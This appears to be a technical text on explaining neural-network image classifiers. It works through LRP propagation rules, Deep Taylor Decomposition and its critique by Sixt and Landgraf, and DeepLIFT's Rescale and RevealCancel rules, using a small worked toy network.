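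With α = 2 and β = 1, even the corrected rule inflated the individual scores on ConvNeXt-Tiny. They added up to the right total, but their absolute values added up to a median of 21 times the logit. Repeated amplification had created most of the positive and negative relevance, which cancelled out only in the total.

LRP-0 and gradient × input also produced different heatmaps in this network, with a rank correlation of only 0.12. LRP-0 was considerably more faithful, scoring 0.216 against 0.063 for gradient × input. One reason is that GELU bends gradually, so its slope at a point, which gradient × input uses, differs from the ratio of its output to its input, which LRP-0 effectively uses.

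### Relevance as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains where the rules come from in another way, by describing the backward pass as a game in which two players move a token from the output towards the input. The token stops if it reaches an inactive neuron and otherwise moves to a neuron below. If it follows a negative weight, the other player takes over. A neuron's score depends on how often the token visits it during each player's turns, and visits during the second player's turns count against it.

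One version of this game gives the gradient, and another gives the whole LRP-αβ family. In the second version, the players choose each move with probability proportional to its contribution. From $h_1$, a token following the positive weights goes to A with probability 3/4 and to B with probability 1/4, which are the shares under z⁺. A token following the negative weight goes to C and changes the player. The constant ε adds an option to stop. The second version fills a gap in the theory, because Deep Taylor Decomposition had justified z⁺ but not LRP-αβ in general.

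The game also leads to new rules. A "temperature" controls how strongly the players prefer the largest contributions, and a temperature of 1 gives ordinary LRP. At 0.5, the probabilities are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so A and B would get 9/10 and 1/10 of the relevance of $h_1$ instead of 3/4 and 1/4. Versions tuned to locate objects did so better than the best standard LRP rule, scoring 0.685 against 0.613 on VGG-16 and 0.719 against 0.711 on ResNet-50. But the standard rules were better at identifying pixels that change the output when altered.

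Sharper scores are therefore not necessarily more faithful. The game doesn't settle which rule to use either. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that a network's architecture allows more than one game, so we have to choose a game instead of a rule.

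## Deep Taylor Decomposition: deriving the propagation rules

The game is a recent attempt to explain where LRP's rules come from. A better-known one is Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2015 and published in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2017. They considered the existing choice of rules mainly heuristic and wanted to derive it from calculus. For hidden neurons their derivation leads to the z⁺ rule, so the method gives the same scores as LRP with z⁺ in every layer, but adds an argument for using that rule.

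### Why expand one neuron at a time

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function $f$ by a linear one, using its value and derivatives at some point $\tilde{x}$:

$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the terms of the sum add up to roughly $f(x)$, and each term can serve as the relevance of one pixel. Montavon and colleagues call such an $\tilde{x}$ a root point. Ideally, it is the same image without the object. In their illustration, $x$ shows a building and $\tilde{x}$ is the same picture with the building blurred. The two images differ only at the building, so the trees and sky around it get no relevance.

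A good root is hard to find for a whole network, because the search has to run the network many times and may fail. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists two further problems from the literature on the method. First, tiny perturbations can change a network's output drastically, so the nearest root may differ from the image too slightly for anyone to see or interpret the difference. Second, the gradient of a deep network is noisy.

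Montavon and colleagues tried the whole-network expansion on a network that used 400 hidden neurons to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The pixel scores did not account for a large part of the output. With a second hidden layer, the heatmaps were noisy as well as incomplete.

One can avoid the search by expanding at a point very close to the image, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. But then almost all of the output stays in $f(\tilde{x})$, which is not assigned to any pixel, and the pixel scores are proportional to the squared derivatives, so they form a kind of saliency map.

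Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately. A single neuron is only a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so a simple formula gives its roots.

### From a root to a propagation rule

Suppose that neuron $k$ already has a relevance $R_k$. To expand it, we need to write $R_k$ as a function of the activations $a_j$ in the layer below. Montavon and colleagues model it as the neuron's activation times a positive factor $c_k$:

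$$R_k \approx c_k\, a_k = c_k\, \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

This form comes from the layer above. If that layer used the z⁺ rule, then

$$R_k = a_k \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}$$

and the sum over $l$ is $c_k$. They argue that it depends mainly on the relevance in higher layers and only weakly on the activations below $k$, so they treat it as a constant. They also tried training a small extra network to predict the relevance from those activations. On the digit task, both versions gave heatmaps of similar quality, but training an extra model for every neuron would be impractical in a large network.

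The next step is to find a root, where the neuron's sum $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ reaches zero. Starting from the actual activations and moving in some direction $v$, we arrive at

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - \frac{z_k}{\sum_i w_{ik} v_i}\, v_j$$

The ReLU has a kink at this point, so the derivation uses the slope on the active side, $c_k w_{jk}$. The first-order term for neuron $j$ is then

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = c_k w_{jk} (a_j - \tilde{a}_j) = \frac{w_{jk} v_j}{\sum_i w_{ik} v_i}\, R_k$$

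These terms are the messages to the layer below. They add up to $R_k$, so they conserve relevance for any $v$. The relevance of neuron $j$ is the sum of the messages it receives from all the neurons it feeds, and the same calculation then repeats one layer down. The only remaining choice is the direction $v$.

ReLU activations are never negative, so the root shouldn't contain negative activations either. Montavon and colleagues shrink the inputs that have positive weights, all in the same proportion, and leave the others unchanged. This means setting $v_j = a_j$ where $w_{jk} > 0$ and $v_j = 0$ elsewhere, which gives the z⁺ rule:

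$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k$$

In the toy network, $h_1$ computes ReLU(A + B − C) from the activations A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2, and has a relevance of 2. Halving A and B brings the sum to zero, so the root is (1.5, 0.5, 2). The messages are 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for A, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for B and −(2 − 2) = 0 for C.

C scores zero because its activation is the same at the root as on the image, so comparing the two can't reveal its effect. In a later paper, Montavon and colleagues note that searching for the root this way guarantees non-negative scores, which they had required from the start. They had acknowledged that this requirement assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. The requirement may be acceptable for a heatmap showing where an object is, but it is a serious restriction for hidden neurons.

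### Other roots, other rules

Montavon and colleagues derived two more rules for the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. If pixels can take any value, one can use the nearest root, which lies in the direction of the weights. With $v_j = w_{jk}$, the formula gives the w² rule:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_i w_{ik}^2}\, R_k$$

Real pixels have a lowest value $l_j \le 0$ and a highest value $u_j \ge 0$. The bounded-pixel rule moves pixels with positive weights towards $l_j$ and pixels with negative weights towards $u_j$:

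$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{x_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - u_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i \big(x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - u_i w_{ik}^-\big)}\, R_k$$

Other LRP rules fit the same formula. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) derives LRP-0 by placing the root at zero, and Sixt and Landgraf give a direction for LRP-γ. The table applies five rules to $h_1$, treating A, B and C as pixels with values from 0 to 4 for the bounded-pixel rule.

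| Rule | Root for h1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (7/3, 1/3, 8/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bounded pixels | (2, 2/3, 8/3) | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| z⁺ | (1.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1, 1/3, 4/3) | 2 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | −2 |

Every row adds up to 2, but C's score ranges from −2 to 2/3. The bounded-pixel rule gives C a positive score because C could have been as high as 4, which would have switched $h_1$ off. This makes sense for pixels, since a filter may respond to dark patches.

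The w² rule doesn't suit hidden neurons, because it can give relevance to neurons that didn't fire. With A = 4, B = 0 and C = 2, $h_1$ is again 2, and the rule gives B a score of 2/3. The root used to derive this score has B = −2/3, which no ReLU neuron can output. Montavon and colleagues therefore use z⁺ for all hidden layers and the other two rules only for pixels.

The expansion also explains why LRP-ε loses relevance. Its scores for $h_1$ with ε = 0.5 were 2.4, 0.8 and −1.6, which add up to 1.6. Expanding at (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), a fifth of the actual activations, gives the same scores. This point isn't a root, because $h_1$ equals 0.4 there, and that 0.4 is the missing relevance.

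To test the method, Montavon and colleagues checked that the scores were non-negative and added up to the output. But their rules guarantee both, so passing this check is little evidence that the scores are faithful. They also applied the method to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The heatmaps covered whole objects, while sensitivity maps put most of the relevance on a few pixels. They judged these heatmaps by eye and referred readers to a separate paper for a broader comparison with other methods.

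### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires every bias to be zero or negative. The search for a z⁺ root shrinks the inputs with positive weights toward zero. Once they reach zero, only negative contributions and the bias remain, so the sum must have reached zero by then unless a positive bias keeps it above zero.

The neuron $h_2$, which computes ReLU(1 − B − C), breaks this assumption because its bias is +1. The problem doesn't show on the toy image, where $h_2$ is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. But if B and C were both 0.2, $h_2$ would be 0.6. Neither input has a positive weight, so the search would have no input to shrink and would find no root.

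Trained networks usually have some positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat each one as an extra neuron that receives a share of the relevance. In the example with B and C at 0.2, the bias would take all the relevance of $h_2$. This workaround is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the derivation.

Sixt and Landgraf found a flaw in the original reason for restricting the biases, which was to guarantee a root at the point where all inputs are zero. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − 1) has zero output and zero slope at a = 0, so an expansion there gives zero for every value of a. The usable root is a = 1, where the neuron starts to respond. The z⁺ rule isn't affected, because its root is at this threshold.

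The factor $c_k$ must also stay nearly constant between the actual activations and the root. For $h_1$ on the toy image, it is exactly 1 throughout, because $h_2$ stays at 0. Suppose instead that A is 3 and B and C are each 0.3. Then $h_1$ is 3, $h_2$ is 0.4 and the logit is 2.2. The z⁺ rule gives all 2.2 to $h_1$, so $c$ is 2.2/3, or about 0.73. If B rises slightly, this relevance rises at a rate of 3, because B now lowers $h_2$ as well as raising $h_1$, but the model with constant $c$ predicts a rate of only 0.73.

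Sixt and Landgraf point out that a global constant can't exist because other inputs can produce entirely different outputs. The approximation can still be accurate nearby. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) uses a similar model for another kind of classifier and states conditions under which the approximation is accurate. For example, it is especially accurate when a single pair of stored training examples dominates the prediction.

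### The objection of Sixt and Landgraf

An early critique, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), called the Taylor foundation of LRP "inappropriate" and attributed LRP's heatmaps to the pattern of active ReLUs and the inputs selected by max-pooling. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the heatmaps of several such methods did not depend on the weights of later layers. Sixt and Landgraf then looked for the cause in the theory.

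Their argument begins with the conditions for using a Taylor expansion. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. Outside that region, nothing limits the error. In the toy network, setting A, B and C to zero brings $h_1$ to zero but also switches $h_2$ on, which makes the logit −2. The LRP-0 scores add up to 2, so expanding the logit from this point gives −2 + 2 = 0 for the image, whose actual logit is 2. The z⁺ root (1.5, 0.5, 2) avoids this error because it lies on the edge of the image's linear region, and $h_2$ stays off between the image and the root.

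Deep networks can have very many linear regions, so each may be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not avoid this restriction. A neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it, so a valid root must lie in the same linear region of the whole network from that layer upwards. The restriction matters less near the output. If only a linear layer separates the neurons from the logit, the gradient is the same everywhere, so no root can fall outside the region.

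Suppose that all roots are valid and that they stay fixed when the input moves slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the recursive expansion then reduces to

$$R_j = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}\,(a_j - \tilde{a}_j)$$

apart from a constant term, which is zero if the relevance at the root is zero. With roots at zero, this is gradient × activation. The method was meant to be more stable than the gradient, but here it multiplies the ordinary gradient by a difference.

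The alternative is to let the root move with the input, as it does under z⁺. For example, raising A from 3 to 4 moves the root of $h_1$ from (1.5, 0.5, 2) to (1.6, 0.4, 2). The scores one layer further down then depend on the derivative of the root. Because the theory does not restrict this derivative, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

Even one layer of the toy network leaves much freedom in choosing the root. Raising C from 2 to 4 also brings $h_1$ to zero, so (3, 1, 4) is a root. It contains no negative activations and lies on the edge of the correct linear region. The resulting scores of 0, 0 and 2 are non-negative and conserve relevance, yet they assign all the relevance to C, the only one of the three neurons that lowered $h_1$. Requiring the nearest root would exclude (3, 1, 4), but it would also exclude the z⁺ root, because the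 w² root is closer to the image than either.

Sixt and Landgraf also measured how often the usual rules choose invalid roots. They built an untrained network with ten inputs, three layers of ten neurons and non-positive biases, and computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 random inputs. With LRP-γ (γ = 1), only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. The true share of valid roots could be lower, since two regions can have the same gradient. In addition, 13.85% of the roots left the network's output exactly unchanged, so they can't explain it. LRP-0, w² and z⁺ also chose some roots whose gradient differed from the input's.

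One small random network is enough to refute the claim that the rules always choose valid roots, but it doesn't show how often they fail in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect the rules to do worse in larger networks because these have more linear regions. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function wouldn't solve the problem, because each additional layer would add higher derivatives whose combined behaviour is unclear.

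### How defenders have replied

One reply is that the method gives good results in practice. In 2022, Leila Arras and colleagues tested networks that answer questions about computer-generated scenes, and found that z⁺ heatmaps highlighted the objects in question particularly well. They suggested that the insensitivity to later layers might dominate only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up and found that the heatmaps changed with the question but not with the answer they were meant to explain. Even good localization wouldn't show that the roots are valid.

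Another response is to use the z⁺ rule in only some layers. By 2019, Montavon and several of his co-authors were recommending different rules for different layers, partly based on which explanations people find easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that combining rules can make the heatmaps depend more on the class, but object that it leaves the choice of root to the user. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats this freedom as normal, describing the root and the treatment of the bias term as the framework's two core design choices.

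Researchers still use Taylor expansions to create rules for new kinds of layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) traces LRP rules for softmax layers in transformers to Deep Taylor Decomposition. The critique doesn't rule out this use as long as nobody takes the derivation as proof that the rule is right. Experiments still have to show whether the rule gives good scores.

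### Relevance as an entropy problem

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri derived LRP's rules without a Taylor expansion, from conservation and a set of target proportions at each neuron. The proportions come from a reference number $\rho_{jk}$ for every connection, such as its contribution $z_{jk}$ in the forward pass. Among all the flows of relevance that conserve the logit, they look for the one whose proportions are closest to those of the reference, by minimizing

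$$\sum_k n_k \sum_j p_{jk} \log \frac{p_{jk}}{q_{jk}}, \qquad p_{jk} = \frac{|R_{j \leftarrow k}|}{n_k}, \qquad q_{jk} = \frac{|\rho_{jk}|}{\sum_i |\rho_{ik}|}$$

where $n_k = \sum_j |R_{j \leftarrow k}|$. The inner sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when the two sets of proportions are equal and positive otherwise. At each neuron, the signs of the flow must also match those of the reference or all be reversed.

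For $h_1$, the absolute values of the contributions 3, 1 and −2 give the proportions 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The scores 1, 1/3 and 2/3 have these proportions and add up to 2, but the sign condition excludes them because C's score is positive while its contribution was negative. The only remaining solution is 3, 1 and −2, the LRP-0 scores. If the reference contains only the positive contributions, the solution is 1.5, 0.5 and 0, as under z⁺.

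The minimum is always zero, because a flow can match any permitted reference exactly. The optimization therefore involves no trade-off. It restates each rule as the unique solution to a precisely defined problem.

This avoids several of the objections. There are no roots that could fall outside a linear region, and no factor $c_k$ that must stay constant. Positive biases aren't a problem either, since each bias is a node with an activation of 1. The main condition is that the reference numbers at a neuron must not add up to zero.

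Gibaru and Nyiri also address the complaint about stability by proving that z⁺ scores don't jump when a ReLU switches, as LRP-0 and gradient × input scores can. As a neuron's activation approaches zero, so does the relevance it receives, and under z⁺ the neuron never passes on more than it received. In the earlier example, where LRP-0's credit to B for suppressing $h_2$ dropped from 0.98 to 0, B's total score under z⁺ only rises from 0.42 to 0.43.

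The tiny noise in their VGG-16 test switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs and changed the winner in 2,785 max-pooling windows. These are the median changes in the heatmaps:

| Rule | Change in heatmap |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| z⁺ | 0.06% |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 (corrected version) | 0.073% |
| LRPN, α set by each neuron's activity | 0.11% |

The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the ReLUs, because the scores can jump under any rule when max pooling selects a different input. They show that z⁺ can be much more stable than gradient × input, as Montavon and colleagues had hoped. The difference is probably smaller for neurons near the output, since fewer ReLUs lie above them.

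With the entropy problem, one can still justify almost any scores by choosing a suitable reference. If the reference at $h_1$ is 0 for A and B and 1 for C, the unique solution gives C the whole relevance of 2, as the root (3, 1, 4) did. The usual references are easier to defend than a hypothetical root because they consist of contributions that the network computed. The stability of z⁺ doesn't prove that its scores are faithful. Its heatmaps for VGG-16 also ranked the pixels almost identically for the most likely and second most likely class, so the new derivation doesn't fix the insensitivity that prompted the critique.

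## DeepLIFT: differences from a reference input

Deep Taylor Decomposition compares each neuron's inputs with a root point that the network may never produce, and the scores depend on the choice of root. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) instead runs the network on both the actual image and one reference input, such as a black image. The network therefore computes two activations for every neuron, and DeepLIFT uses the differences between them to explain why the logit differs between the two inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues first described DeepLIFT in a 2016 preprint. Their 2017 paper added a second rule for nonlinear steps, and the two rules can give the same neuron's contribution opposite signs.

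### Multipliers

Let $a_j^0$ be neuron $j$'s activation on the reference input, and let $\Delta a_j = a_j - a_j^0$ be its difference from the reference. DeepLIFT gives the neuron a contribution $R_j$ to the change in the target logit, $\Delta y$. By completeness, or summation-to-delta, the contributions of a full layer add up to $\Delta y$. To compute them, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the neuron's own change:

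$$m_{jy} = \frac{R_j}{\Delta a_j}$$

It resembles a derivative, but it covers the whole change from the reference instead of a tiny one. Multipliers also follow a chain rule. If $k$ runs over the neurons in the next layer up, then

$$m_{jy} = \sum_k m_{jk}\, m_{ky}$$

This rule preserves the total. If the contributions to each neuron $k$ add up to $\Delta a_k$, then

$$\sum_j m_{jy}\,\Delta a_j = \sum_k m_{ky} \sum_j m_{jk}\,\Delta a_j = \sum_k m_{ky}\,\Delta a_k = \Delta y$$

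One backward pass therefore gives the multipliers for every layer, just as backpropagation gives the gradients. A hidden neuron's score is its multiplier times $\Delta a_j$. We still need to choose the multipliers for a single step.

### The linear rule and the Rescale rule

For a weighted sum $z = \sum_j w_j a_j + b$, the change is $\Delta z = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta a_j$, so the multiplier of each $a_j$ is its weight $w_j$. The bias is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels and, unlike in LRP, never receives a share.

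A ReLU has only one input, the sum $z$, so summation-to-delta leaves no choice about its overall multiplier. It must be the change in output divided by the change in input:

$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

The Rescale rule applies this multiplier to every term in the sum. When $z$ is very close to $z^0$, the software uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by almost zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with this rule is ordinary backpropagation, except that the multiplier replaces the slope of each nonlinear function.

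Suppose that the reference image leaves A, B and C in the toy network at zero.

| | On the image | On the reference | Difference | Multiplier of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum inside h1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| h1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum inside h2 | −2 | 1 | −3 | |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 |

The weights from $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the logit are 1 and −2. The chain rule gives A a multiplier of 1. B's multiplier is 1 through $h_1$ plus (−1) × 1/3 × (−2) = 2/3 through $h_2$, or 5/3 in total. C's multiplier is −1 + 2/3 = −1/3. Multiplying by the activations 3, 1 and 2 gives scores of A = 3, B = 5/3 and C = −2/3, which add up to 4.

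Unlike gradient × activation and LRP-0, DeepLIFT gives B and C credit for turning off $h_2$, because $h_2$ was active on the reference. Its fall from 1 to 0 raised the logit by 2, and the Rescale rule divides this 2 in proportion to the changes in B and C, giving 2/3 to B and 4/3 to C.

Rescale also gets the right answer in the two tiny networks where gradient × activation failed. For min(a, 1) at a = 2 it gives 1, and for max(a − 1, 0) at a = 1.1 it gives 0.1.

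### RevealCancel

Rescale can still miss a neuron when two neurons matter jointly. Suppose the output is the smaller of two activations P and Q, which a network can compute as P − ReLU(P − Q). If P is 3, Q is 1 and the reference is zero, the output is 1. Rescale gives all of it to Q and nothing to P. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, since the output would be zero without P. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that their own method, integrated gradients, also gives everything to the smaller input, while Shapley values split the output evenly. They find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Ablation results support the even split, since zeroing either neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0.

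The RevealCancel rule separates the positive changes entering a ReLU, $\Delta z^+$, from the negative ones, $\Delta z^-$. It measures the effect of each group both before and after adding the other group, and averages the two results:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

$$\Delta h^- = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\big]$$

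The two groups then have separate multipliers, $\Delta h^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta h^-/\Delta z^-$. In the example with P and Q, each neuron now gets 0.5.

In the toy network, A and B raise the sum inside $h_1$ by 4 and C lowers it by 2. The rise of 4 takes $h_1$ from 0 to 4 if it is applied first, and from 0 to 2 if it is applied after C's reduction. The average increase is 3, so the positive multiplier is 3/4. C's reduction has no effect if it is applied first, because $h_1$ can't go below zero, but it lowers $h_1$ by 2 if it is applied after the rise. The average change is −1, so the negative multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. Inside $h_2$ both changes are negative, so nothing cancels and the multiplier is 1/3, as before.

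| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h1, Rescale | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Through h1, RevealCancel | 9/4 | 3/4 | −1 | 2 |
| Through h2, either rule | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| **Rescale, total** | **3** | **5/3** | **−2/3** | **4** |
| **RevealCancel, total** | **9/4** | **17/12** | **1/3** | **4** |
| Shapley values | 7/3 | 11/6 | −1/6 | 4 |

C's score changes sign between the two rules because C has two opposite effects of similar size. Both rules assign it +4/3 for silencing $h_2$. Rescale also assigns it the full −2 for lowering $h_1$, which makes its total −2/3, while RevealCancel assigns it only −1, which makes its total +1/3.

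Shrikumar and colleagues present RevealCancel as an improved approximation to Shapley values. In this example, its scores are much closer to the Shapley value for A, somewhat further off for B, and equally far off for C, but in the opposite direction. The remaining error arises because RevealCancel groups all the negative changes together and divides their combined effect in proportion to their size. C therefore gets twice as much as B for silencing $h_2$, whereas Shapley values give them 1 each.

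The problem with joint effects also occurs in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial DNA sequences. One of its outputs should be high only when a sequence contains two short patterns, GATA1 and TAL1. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave TAL1 a score of zero or less on sequences that contained both. RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

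Using RevealCancel in the convolutional layers as well made the DNA scores noisier. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(P − Q − 1) outputs zero both when P = Q = 3 and at a reference of P = Q = 0. Rescale therefore passes nothing through it, but RevealCancel gives P a contribution of 1 and Q a contribution of −1. If P and Q are noise that the neuron's threshold is meant to filter out, these contributions are noise too. On handwritten digits, however, RevealCancel did best when used in every layer. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) scored hidden neurons using Rescale for convolutional layers and RevealCancel for fully connected ones. This mixed setting predicted the effect of ablation better than Rescale alone. Only the rules above the scored layer affect a neuron's score, so for neurons in the last convolutional layer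 this setting is equivalent to using RevealCancel alone.

### Choosing the reference

A DeepLIFT score measures how much a neuron contributes to the difference between the logit on the image and the logit on the reference, so changing the reference can change the score. Suppose another reference image leaves A and B at zero but gives C an activation of 4. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are then inactive on the reference, and the logit is 0. From the reference to the image, the sum inside $h_1$ rises by 6, from −4 to 2, while $h_1$ rises by 2, so its multiplier is 1/3. The table gives the Rescale scores for both references.

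| A, B and C on the reference | Logit on the reference | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 3 | 5/3 | −2/3 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Average | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

C's score is now positive because C lowers $h_1$ and is less active on the image than on the reference. No neuron receives a score for deactivating $h_2$, because $h_2$ is already inactive on the reference. If C's activation had been 2 on the reference, as it is on the image, Rescale would have given C a score of zero, however much the network's output depended on it.

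Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the method's original software, recommends choosing a reference that keeps the properties the user doesn't care about and scrambles those of interest. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using a blurred copy of the photo as the reference made the outlines of objects stand out. A black reference gave more confusing results, possibly because the scores then also reflected colour. *DeepLIFT* also recommends checking that the network's output on the reference is as expected, and describes the choice of an optimal reference as an open problem.

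A good reference needs more than a near-zero class score. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photo of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation that brings its score for "elephant" to zero. Comparing a photo of an elephant with this image would mix features of the elephant with artefacts of the perturbation. They prefer an image without signal, such as a black image or pure noise.

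DeepSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, averages the scores over many references. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, the scores then add up to the difference between the output on the image and the average output on the references, and they approximate Shapley values. In the toy example this difference is 2 − (−1) = 3. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one reference, but it can also hide disagreement between them. C's average of 0 suggests that it didn't matter, although it scored −2/3 and 2/3. The separate scores are therefore worth checking before averaging.

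*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, likewise recommends trying several references and checking the results against integrated gradients or occlusion.

The reference can also cause problems at max-pooling layers. Suppose that two neurons in a pooling window have activations of 4 and 2 on the reference and 1 and 2 on the image. The maximum falls from 4 to 2. With the ordinary gradient for pooling, only the second neuron can receive a score, because it is the largest on the image. But its activation hasn't changed, so its score is zero and the fall of 2 isn't assigned to any neuron. DeepSHAP's software can also assign changes to the neuron that was largest on the reference, which keeps the total correct. The Kundaje Lab's developers say that the gradient version has not caused them noticeable problems.

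### Logits, and the mean over classes

The choice between explaining logits and probabilities is particularly important for DeepLIFT because its scores add up to the output's difference from its reference value. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid applied to the sum of two activations. At the reference, both activations are 0 and the output is 0.5. If the first activation is 100 and the second is 0, the output is almost 1 and the first neuron gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, so the first neuron gets only 0.25, although its activation hasn't changed. If DeepLIFT explains the sum instead, the first neuron gets 100 in both cases.

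But a logit can rise without making its class more likely, if the other logits rise too. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the neuron's mean contribution over all $n$ classes:

$$R'_j(x, c) = R_j(x, c) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} R_j(x, k)$$

Subtracting the mean over classes from the final layer's weights, as they had proposed in 2016, has the same effect.

In the toy network with a zero reference, the rival class again has the logit A − 2.5. With Rescale, A contributes 3 to both logits, while B and C contribute nothing to the rival logit. After the subtraction, the scores for the target class are 0 for A, 5/6 for B and −1/3 for C.

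The correction has much less effect when there are many classes. If there were 1,000 classes and A contributed 3 to only these two, its mean contribution would be 0.006 and its score would be 2.994. Subtracting the mean removes what a neuron contributes equally to all classes, but little of what it contributes only to the target and its closest rival.

### Two networks with the same function

The main objection to DeepLIFT comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. They argue that two networks which give the same output for every input should also receive the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients meet it, because they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT doesn't, and their example consists of two small networks:

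$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are always equal. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ both equal 1, and at a reference input of zero both equal 0.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), f | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), g | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, f and g | 1.5 | −0.5 |

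The difference arises because the networks subtract 1 at different points. $f$ subtracts it after combining $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the final ReLU halves both contributions. $g$ subtracts it inside $x_1$'s own ReLU, which reduces only $x_1$'s contribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which they say doesn't hold for ratios of finite differences. Their formula is wrong, because the intermediate differences cancel and the two sides are equal whenever no denominator is zero. The problem arises when a neuron has several inputs, because its change can then be divided among them in many ways.

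RevealCancel passes this test, with scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but it fails others. If an extra neuron without a ReLU first computes B − C, and $h_1$ then adds A, the function stays the same. But the extra neuron's overall change is −1, so RevealCancel now places B's contribution in the negative group along with C's. Through $h_1$, A's score rises from 2.25 to 2.5 and B's falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Rescale gives A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and −2 in both cases.

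LRP has the same weakness. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes adding neurons to the classifier VGG-19 whose contributions cancel in the next layer, leaving the network's function unchanged. LRP's z⁺ rule ignores the negative half of each cancelling pair, so it moved nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that could not affect the output. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule keeps the signs, so the contributions of an exactly duplicated pair would cancel.

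The order of operations can also change the relevance scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* considers a product of three numbers with a relevance of 24, where each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two inputs. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

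In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues concede that DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure and could give "slightly different results for functionally equivalent networks". The difference can be more than slight, since $x_2$'s score doubles in the example above. They recommend DeepLIFT for its speed and good results in their tests, but say it may not always be preferable to integrated gradients.

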